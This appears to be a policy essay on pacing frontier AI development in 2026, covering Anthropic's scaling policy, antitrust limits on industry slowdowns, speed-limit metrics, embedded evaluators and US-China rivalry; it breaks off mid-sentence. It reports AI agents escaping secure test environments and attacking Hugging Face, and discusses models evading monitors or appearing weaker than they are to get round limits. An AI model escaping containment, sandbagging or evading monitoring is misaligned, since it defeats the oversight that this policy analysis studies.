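Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution, and calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Other developers can also copy published safety techniques.

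The evidence for the hiring effect is mainly his own account, but rivals have copied some of what Anthropic does. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators within days of Anthropic making the same promise. On 29 September 2026 both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Zuckerberg's Meta, Huang's Nvidia and Musk's xAI. According to Gan, the accord commits each company to monitor its models, check its own controls, admit an independent auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. Anthropic's example may have helped bring about the accord, though the White House and the Hugging Face attack probably mattered too.

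A company loses little of its lead by following these practices. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such safety measures help less than one might expect, because developers who feel safer go faster. If all three developers raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%.

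Amodei admits to "a real tension" in his strategy. A leading company has more influence over the others, but it also speeds up the whole field. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that some of the safety researchers who have broken with Anthropic argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day it listed its shares.

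To justify the strategy, Anthropic would have to show that the practices it spreads reduce the danger more than its own progress increases it. The reduction is easy to see when OpenAI copies a policy, but nobody has measured the increase, which depends on how fast other companies would have moved if Anthropic had stayed behind.

### Do customers, courts and investors reward safety?

Zuckerberg and Huang think that companies already have enough reason to be careful. Gan's model can be used to roughly test the liability half of their argument. If the law made each developer count all the danger its own research adds, instead of a third of it, the risk in the model would fall from 75% to 33%. One developer slowing down alone can't reduce the risk nearly as much, so Zuckerberg is right that liability could do a lot. But the developers would still be competing for the lead, and the risk would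 be more than five times as high as under a common rule.

Real liability is weaker than this, because a company can lose only what it has. Imagine a company worth $1 trillion with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The average harm is $1 trillion, but the company's average loss is at most $10 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $20 billion on removing the danger, although everyone else would gain far more than that if it did. Governments could narrow this gap by requiring insurance, or by fining companies for unsafe practices before anyone gets hurt.

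Huang relies more on customers. Huamani quotes him as saying, "The market forces are already there." Customers punish a product that fails them, but they have less reason to punish a company for harming somebody else, and Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test. The first incident also didn't solve the problem. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time. OpenAI stopped both times without waiting for its rivals, which supports Zuckerberg's view that a company can act alone, but each time it stopped after the failure had happened.

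Investors also have a lot at stake. About 40% of the value of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, and a third of American wealth is in the same shares. A developer that has ordered data centres must pay for them whether or not it has a new model to sell. It can offset some of this cost by moving chips from training to serving customers, but in a long slowdown its existing models would fall further and further behind its rivals'.

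So far investors have not penalized Anthropic for slowing down. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced its delay, even though it said the delay might grow longer and that it was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. One morning's trading is weak evidence. Investors may have expected a short delay to cost nothing, or may have liked the rules Amodei wanted for everyone. A delay long enough for a competitor to take Anthropic's customers would be a better test.

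### Anthropic's promise to stop

Altman thinks a company's caution should not depend on its competitors, and has said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Anthropic used to have such a policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), like the first version in 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low.

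Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The version in force in early December 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. In it, the company argues that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

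Anthropic's current promises depend on its rivals. The first two in the table apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
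| All competitors with such models can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

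The last row describes the situation people worry about most, and the one in which a promise to stop would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Altman's criticism therefore fits this policy better than it fits Amodei's essay. Anthropic does promise some things whatever its rivals do, including regular reports on its models' risks and outside review of those reports, but it no longer makes that kind of promise about stopping.

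Anthropic's argument for the change is reasonable if a careful company at the frontier makes the other companies safer. Gan's model cannot test whether it does, because all the developers in it put the same effort into safety. The drawback of the change is that Anthropic has shown it can withdraw a promise to stay careful when the race gets closer. In the race between two teams, a careful team reduces the danger because its rival can count on it to stay careful. Anthropic's board can approve a new version of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company.

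The LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that people could easily read Anthropic's old policy as a promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was such a promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That would start a race to the bottom, even though Anthropic is the company that most wants competitors to push each other toward higher standards.

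The second row of the table gives more reason for hope, because Anthropic says it would be careful if all the other developers were. In both race models, a developer would cheat even then, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's stated position instead fits what game theorists call a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Players in a stag hunt will cooperate without the threat of a penalty if they have good evidence that the others will too. No developer has yet had the chance to show that it would be careful if the others were.

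### Why companies can't simply agree

The companies could try to give one another that assurance by agreeing to slow down together, but American law may forbid it. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money, much as they do when competitors fix prices.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the current name of Musk's AI company. They want to represent subscribers across the country. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies made an illegal agreement when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed the essay. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is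 now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that their lawyers built the complaint from the companies' public statements. The lawyers also cite the July employees' statement as an early sign of coordination.

Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, especially when the executives had different plans. A private deal on how fast to train models would be much riskier for them, and a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to dangerous work. The justices held that the association could not defend its ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

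According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers object to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, which they call a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking for regulation. If the subscribers win, a company could still slow down alone, though this option hurts it most and achieves least. Companies would need the government's help for anything more effective.

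The Department of Justice weighs the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against their harm to competition, so shared methods for testing models are more likely to survive antitrust review than an agreement to limit the speed of development. Gan notes that even the White House accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, may raise antitrust concerns. Altman is right that OpenAI can begin its safety work without an antitrust exemption, as long as it works alone.

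Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. To keep companies from using it to divide up the market, the government could exclude talk of prices or customers, send an official to the meetings, let smaller developers take part and set an end date. An American waiver would not protect the companies from competition authorities in Europe or elsewhere. It would also allow an agreement without requiring one, so Zuckerberg, who doesn't want an agreement, could stay out and keep training.

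A law that set the same limit for every developer would address both problems, because companies wouldn't need an agreement with one another and none could gain by staying out. But President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", so a court may decide before Congress does how far the companies can cooperate.

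## How could a limit on speed work and be checked?

Legislators setting one limit for all developers would first have to decide what to limit. Nobody can measure the speed of AI progress directly, so they would need to limit something that rises and falls with it. Companies in a close race would have good reason to look for a way around that limit. The table lists the main things legislators could limit.

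| What to limit | How to measure it | How a company could get round it | How inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Operations used in training, or chips assigned to research | Find better algorithms, or split one training run into several | Count chips and read data centre logs |
| Training starts | Dates of large training runs | Keep training an old model, or call a run an experiment | Look at what the chips are running |
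| Capability gains | Pretraining loss or test scores | Make a model look weaker than it is | Run their own tests on internal models |
| Use of new models in AI research | Days between the end of training and the first research use | Use an unfinished version, or label capability research as safety work | Read records of who uses which model, and for what |
| Release | Launch date | Keep using the model inside the company | Watch for the launch |

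A limit on release is the easiest to check, but it covers the least. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. It is still building them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that the company's latest charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the November one scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. Holding these models back prevents customers from misusing them, but a model could still escape during an internal test, and researchers can still use the models to build their successors.

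### Computing power and pretraining loss

California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations already looks out of date. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). If his figure covers everything the law counts, most of those models are not frontier models under California law.

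Legislators could lower the cap, but they would have to keep lowering it. If better algorithms have the same effect as tripling computing power each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a fixed cap would allow nine times as much effective computing power after two years. A cap would also hold back some abilities more than others. *Prescriptive Scaling* (2026) compares the best scores that models reach with a given amount of computing power. On four of six kinds of task, those scores stayed fairly stable over time, but in mathematics they kept rising.

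On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that accounts for better algorithms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness abilities that a model gains in pretraining, when it learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how well it has learned. At each prediction, the model gives some probability p to the piece of text that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, making it as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words.

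Pachocki suggests that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they reach an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, measured on text from the company's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Under a rule that held companies to the old rate, OpenAI would take about seven years to make the pretraining progress it now makes in one.

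But models can improve while their loss barely changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI made its models far more capable through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. A limit on loss would barely have slowed OpenAI down.

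Mowshowitz also called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, and complained that it had not named a better measure. Anthropic did both four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), shares the loss curve of the Claude models and objects to using loss as a limit. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.88, and scores 137. A cap between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A speed limit needs an upper bound on capabilities, but Kaplan writes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

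A company could also cheat with almost no sacrifice, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Honest companies would respond to a cap by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is the riskier stage for alignment. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Companies could also spend the time under a cap looking for better training methods, a problem that Lorica (2026) relays in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and that would add to the overhang.

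These are strong objections to a cap on loss alone, which is not quite what Pachocki proposed. Loss still helps forecast how strong a model will be before training ends. The two companies cannot yet compare their figures, because each measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Evaluators could solve most of this by testing every company's models on a secret collection of new text and calculating the loss per character. They would still need to confirm that each company had handed over the model it was using.

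Kaplan would add three other measurements to loss:

- *Capabilities after all training*, using a benchmark index like the one above. The points on such an index depend on how its designers combine the benchmarks, so a rise of ten points need not mean the same thing at 130 as at 150.
- *The ability to evade monitoring*. Testers can ask a model to do something forbidden while a monitor watches, and count how often it succeeds. A model that recognises the test might hold back.
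- *How much AI speeds up AI research*. This is closest to what people are worried about, but it is also the hardest to measure. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied so widely that a regulator could not use them to enforce a legal limit of two.

### Amodei's five principles

After asking companies to slow down, Amodei outlined a five-part law in his November essay. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and he wants Congress to bind his competitors as well as Anthropic, as Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*.

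1. *Risk assessment.* A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, instead of waiting until release. It also discloses serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed outsiders test each model. The government can block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier developer gives outside inspectors roughly the access its employees have.
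4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen this substantially.
5. *Pacing.* A company may not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The last of these is the most ambitious, and it depends on tests that do not yet exist. To enforce a threshold, testers must show that a model is below it. METR (2026) tried to do this in June, in its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5*. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did so well that the results could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied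 partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. A regulator trying to block a model on this kind of evidence, or a company trying to prove its model was safe, would face a long argument.

Lifland doubts that the government can avoid such arguments while risk assessment is so undeveloped. He still supports letting the government block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work. But he would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips without agreeing on how dangerous a model is, though they would have to check that companies weren't passing off research as work for customers.

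### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

A ban on using AI to build AI would be impractical because companies have used models to help with their own research for years, even for routine tasks such as writing code to filter data. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their own successors without people taking part or understanding the result. A waiting period gives people time to study each model before it helps to produce the next.

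Suppose researchers need T days of work to turn one model into a better one, and can do none of it during a wait of w days. Each cycle then takes T + w days, so progress runs at T/(T + w) of its former speed. The middle column of the table shows the result when T is 45, a number chosen only for the example.

| Length of wait | Speed if all work stops | Speed if work continues at half pace |
|---|---|---|
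| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 76% | 87% |
| 60 days | 43% | 60% |
| 90 days | 33% | 50% |

In practice, researchers could keep working during the wait by preparing data, designing experiments and using the previous model. The last column shows the cycle length if they work at half the pace the new model would allow. In a 60-day wait they would get through 30 days' worth of work and have only 15 left, so the cycle would take 75 days instead of 105. If the previous model were nearly as useful as the new one, the wait would hardly slow them.

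The effect is therefore largest when each new model speeds up research a great deal, which is when Amodei most wants a limit. A fixed wait also slows research by a larger proportion as research gets faster. If AI shortened the cycle from 45 days to 10 and no work could overlap with the wait, a 90-day wait would cut research to 10% of its speed without the wait. A company could complete at most four cycles a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait, however good its models became.

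A more detailed model from Lifland's group gives smaller delays. Even if a wait of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption, it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by only about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. In the illustration, by contrast, a 60-day wait with no overlap would stretch eight months of progress to almost 19. The estimates probably differ mostly because some work can go on without the newest model.

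A company could weaken the rule further without openly breaking it. It could use an unfinished version of a model before the waiting period starts, or improve its models in steps too small to count as "significantly greater capabilities". Anthropic's version lets safety and security teams use the new model from the first day. They need to, since the purpose of the wait is to study the model. But many techniques that make a model more reliable also make it more capable, so an inspector would have to look at what researchers were asking the model to do.

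### What Anthropic has imposed on itself

Reuters noted, in a report that Parekh relays, that Anthropic's 14 days are far fewer than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law. A company that waited 90 days alone would lose much more ground to its rivals, so the gap fits Amodei's view that only a common rule can make longer waits workable. He describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, but a 14-day wait will provide little evidence of how a 90-day rule would work.

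The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model works differently, because it limits when training starts. The company wanted the time mainly for security and alignment work, Lotz reports. It has put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, many with its models' help. The delay is more convincing than a pause with no plan because this work is specific and relates to the next model's safety.

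Still, only the company knew its original schedule. Another developer could announce a six-week delay from a date it had never expected to meet. A law could avoid this problem by setting a minimum time between large training runs. Inspectors could check compliance against the computer logs without knowing what anyone had planned.

### Inspectors inside the company

Most of the evidence needed to check any of these limits is inside the companies, so someone has to go in and look. Some banking supervisors work alongside a bank's staff, on behalf of a regulator that can punish the bank. Anthropic has adopted a similar kind of access, but the people given it have no power to punish the company.

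On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can make it redact certain sensitive findings, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they inspect.

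These terms are better than those of METR's earlier review of Anthropic's August report on the risks of misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review entirely, but it did not, and it redacted nothing.

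METR's reports of 5 November show how much more people can learn with wider access. METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It also used private data to check the company's judgement that its July models had not reached its early warning threshold for automated AI research, and thought it plausible that they had. Anthropic removed much of the best evidence for the estimate, but METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on what was missing, so readers could tell how much they were taking on trust.

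SE Gyges, a blogger, argued in September, before the team had started, that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

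METR has criticised Anthropic in public, though the worry about friendship is reasonable. In May METR wrote that it did not think an earlier Anthropic risk report adequately supported its own conclusion, and its November finding about the warning threshold was also unwelcome. The other two complaints are harder to answer. Six people cannot follow everything that happens in a company large enough to be moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. If they find that Anthropic has broken its 14-day rule, they can publish that, but they cannot make the company stop using the model.

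Amodei's proposed law would fill part of this gap, since companies could no longer send the evaluators away and a government agency could act on what they found. (Who should hold that power is a separate dispute.) The law would work better if it gave evaluators simple things to check. They can use records to tell whether researchers used a model before its waiting period ended, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had improved its models 20% too fast.

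### Too weak or too strict?

Lifland supports compulsory risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and he likes waiting periods. His main complaint is that they would add only a few months, when he thinks safety needs many years.

Mowshowitz is more doubtful about the reasoning behind the plan. He says Amodei asserts, with little argument, that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He concedes that this is true of most problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a law that brought every company up to those standards could do harm by leading people to think the problem was under control. But he agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from being sued.

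Huang and President Trump, by contrast, oppose a common slowdown of any length. Their best argument against a waiting period is that it treats all companies alike. A developer with excellent safeguards would have to wait as long as a careless developer before using its new model in capability research, even if the model had passed every test. Any discovery that depended on a later model would also be delayed. Amodei could partly answer this objection by letting companies earn a shorter wait, but the agency would then have to judge their safeguards, and a fixed number of days is attractive because it requires no such judgement.

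The objection is stronger if the limit does not bind every developer. In the table's worst case, a company slowed to a third of its normal speed would make four months' progress in a year and fall eight months behind a rival that was normally just as fast and ignored the limit. Amodei reckons American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

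## Does rivalry between the United States and China rule out a slower pace?

President Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that China would use it to catch up. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Collins (2026) reports that he told reporters in mid-September 2026 that the United States was leading China in AI and "frankly, I want to keep it that way".

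*US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks also worry that China is eroding America's lead. AI companies did much to spread this argument. The Chinese news site Guancha, in *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), relays The Guardian's observation that the industry had been making Trump's case for years. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a new Manhattan Project to reach superintelligence before China, and within months a commission that advises Congress on China took up the idea.

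Rivalry with China rules out a slower pace only if America's lead is short, China would not slow down too, and whoever builds powerful AI first gains a decisive advantage. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He and Trump both want America to stay ahead, but Amodei would give up some of the lead for safety, while Trump would keep all of it.

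### How long is the lead?

Amodei estimates the lead at six to twelve months, which is close to the "several months or more" given in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Both estimates suggest that the lead is short, but neither is precise.

Comparisons of public models may understate the American lead over China. Anthropic's best unreleased model scores well above any model it sells, and Chinese developers may be holding less back. Each month of lead also represents more improvement when AI progresses faster, so if American progress has doubled in speed, a six-month lead now represents as much improvement as a twelve-month lead did before.

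The American lead is surprisingly short given how few advanced chips China makes. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* describes an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, reaches 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese developers keep up by smuggling chips, renting American computing power in foreign data centres, and copying American models. They may also use their chips more efficiently.

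### How to spend a lead

A country that is 12 months ahead can delay its own progress by 12 months before an equally fast rival catches up. It can use up the lead quickly by stopping, or gradually by slowing down. The rival's speed also matters. In the table, America starts 12 months ahead, and each country's speed is given as a share of America's normal speed. Each cell shows how long China takes to catch up and, in brackets, how far America has delayed its own progress by then.

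| American speed | China at 75% | China at 100% | China at 150% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (a full stop) | 16 months (16) | 12 months (12) | 8 months (8) |
| 50% | 48 months (24) | 24 months (12) | 12 months (6) |
| 75% | Never | 48 months (12) | 16 months (4) |

In the last column, China is catching up by copying and would draw level within two years even if America never slowed down. America gains the most extra time in this case by stopping at once, because if it slowed down gradually, China's copying would erase most of the lead anyway. In the first column, a shortage of chips holds China back, and America could run at three-quarters of its normal speed indefinitely and stay 12 months ahead. With a six-month lead, every number in the table would halve.

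Catching up is easier than overtaking, because a rival can copy only what somebody has already built. China's progress might therefore slow once it reached the frontier, particularly if it still had fewer chips. So the table shows when the United States would lose its lead, which may be long before it fell seriously behind.

Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work, but a lead of six to twelve months allows a year at most, and using all of it would leave America level with China. He therefore wants to lengthen the lead. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if they stopped the evasion of chip controls and the copying of models. A lead of that size would cover the time he wants. But he also fears that AI agents could be capable of catastrophic damage within six to twelve months of his September essay, so America might need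 the extra time before it had lengthened its lead.

### Should America sell China chips?

Export controls are the main way to lengthen the lead. American companies need a licence to sell their most advanced AI chips to China, and the United States and its allies also restrict sales of the machines that make such chips. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate that access to these chips and machines is "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). No government can ration talent or ideas in the same way. Amodei wants tighter controls.

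Huang wants Nvidia to sell chips to Chinese developers. He has long argued that if they cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, which will use the money to improve until it can compete with Nvidia everywhere. He would rather have the world's developers, including China's, depend on American technology. Nvidia would also earn a great deal from the sales, just as Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors.

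If the forecast for Huawei is right, Amodei has the better case for the next few years, because Huawei cannot soon replace the chips that Nvidia doesn't sell. But the forecast comes from an analysis that Anthropic chose to cite. Huang's argument is stronger over a decade, because protected demand could turn Huawei into a serious rival in that time. They therefore disagree partly about which period matters. Amodei thinks AI will matter most to geopolitics in the next three to five years, and he would probably accept a stronger Huawei in 2036 in return for a longer lead in 2028. Someone who expects slower progress in AI has less reason to make that trade.

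### The dispute over distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from another company's chips without owning them. The developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and the dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have used thousands of fake accounts to copy American models, and in July it told Washington that these companies were quickly closing the gap this way, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

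Xiao Qian, who helps run an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says Amodei wants to cut Chinese companies off from American models to protect Anthropic's business from the threat of Chinese open models (People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026)). She may be right about his motive, but we can't infer from it how much Chinese developers owe to distillation.

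If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, they will have less to copy when American companies slow down, so the American lead will last longer than a simple calculation implies. Blocking distillation will do little to extend the lead if they rely mostly on their own research. Anthropic's pause in releasing new frontier models offers a rough test, because competitors cannot query a model they have no access to. If the gap between American internal models and the best Chinese ones widens over the next year, copying was probably important.

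### Would China refuse to slow down?

Chinese officials criticized Amodei's essay. They said the calls for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook", and Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. People's Daily took these comments from the Global Times, a state-run newspaper that is unlikely to quote a Chinese expert who agrees with Amodei. Even so, Xiang has found a real difficulty. Rivals can negotiate while they compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union would almost certainly not have signed a treaty whose stated purpose was to keep it behind.

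In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the American side. They argue that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that Washington threaten to slow China's progress through trade restrictions unless China joins a mutual slowdown. America would then have to be willing to relax export controls in return for a good agreement. Keeping the controls even while the two countries cooperate on safety, as Amodei wants, gives China less reason to agree.

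China's own proposals put more weight on development. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a group of mostly Chinese experts led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, calls for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance and for every country to have equal opportunities to develop and use AI. It blames export controls for a "zero-sum game mindset" that makes countries less able and less willing to work together on safety. It also describes China's rules on labelling AI-generated content and assessing its safety, its national safety framework, which covers loss of control, and its proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

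These proposals show that Chinese institutions take the risks seriously, including the risk that most worries Amodei. But the proposals are mainly about how people use AI and which countries help to govern it, so they offer little basis for an agreement with the United States to limit the speed of development.

Some Chinese developers also feel trapped in the race. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that AI would probably match his specialist skills within a year. He kept working because other companies would build such systems anyway, and said "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He added that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, in a passage translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Geoff Penington of OpenAI expressed similar regret about the pace when he signed the July statement. One blog post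 isn't enough to show what Chinese developers in general think, but Liu's reasons for racing would be weaker if the Americans slowed down and did not try to keep the most advanced AI for themselves.

The claim that China will not slow down is too strong. China has given every sign that it would reject a slowdown designed to keep it behind, and it has not proposed one on any other terms. Nobody knows whether it would accept equal limits, because the United States has not offered them.

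### Would the first to arrive win?

Amodei fears that if China led in AI, it could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-controlled drones. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, objects that a better model is not enough to produce drones, because a country also needs minerals, factories, engineers and energy. He thinks people should ask what one side could do to the other. In his view, China would have a serious advantage if it could launch cyberattacks on American weapons and America could neither detect the attacks nor repair the damage, but not if its models merely ranked higher on benchmarks.

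A lead of a few months would be decisive only if AI research sped up so much that the country behind could never catch up. The acceleration at Anthropic makes this more plausible than it was a year ago. But the same speed that made a lead so valuable would also make a safe outcome less likely, because the leading country would have very little time to check whether it could control its systems.

Amodei replies in part that Chinese projects would take alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". That description was too favorable in September 2026, two months after the public learned that an American company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. An American victory in the race would protect democracies only if the American systems did what their developers wanted.

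A large lead could also be dangerous in itself. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were about to reach human-level AI. Chinese leaders who expected to be at America's mercy in two years would have a reason to act now. This is a problem for both Trump and Amodei, because the lead they want would frighten China.

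These arguments make a delay of a few months look less risky than Trump suggests, because either the lead is not decisive or the race to secure it is itself dangerous. They do not show that the United States can ignore a Chinese lead. A delay of several years that China did not join would be much harder to defend, because China could use that time to build factories and weapons as well as models.

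### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump has rejected a slowdown, but he has been willing to talk to China about safety. In May 2026 he said that he and President Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, including in biology, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026) cites a poll in which 77% of Americans supported such a deal and 9% opposed it.

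Xi visited Washington in September. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements that both governments published afterwards. They agreed on two things:

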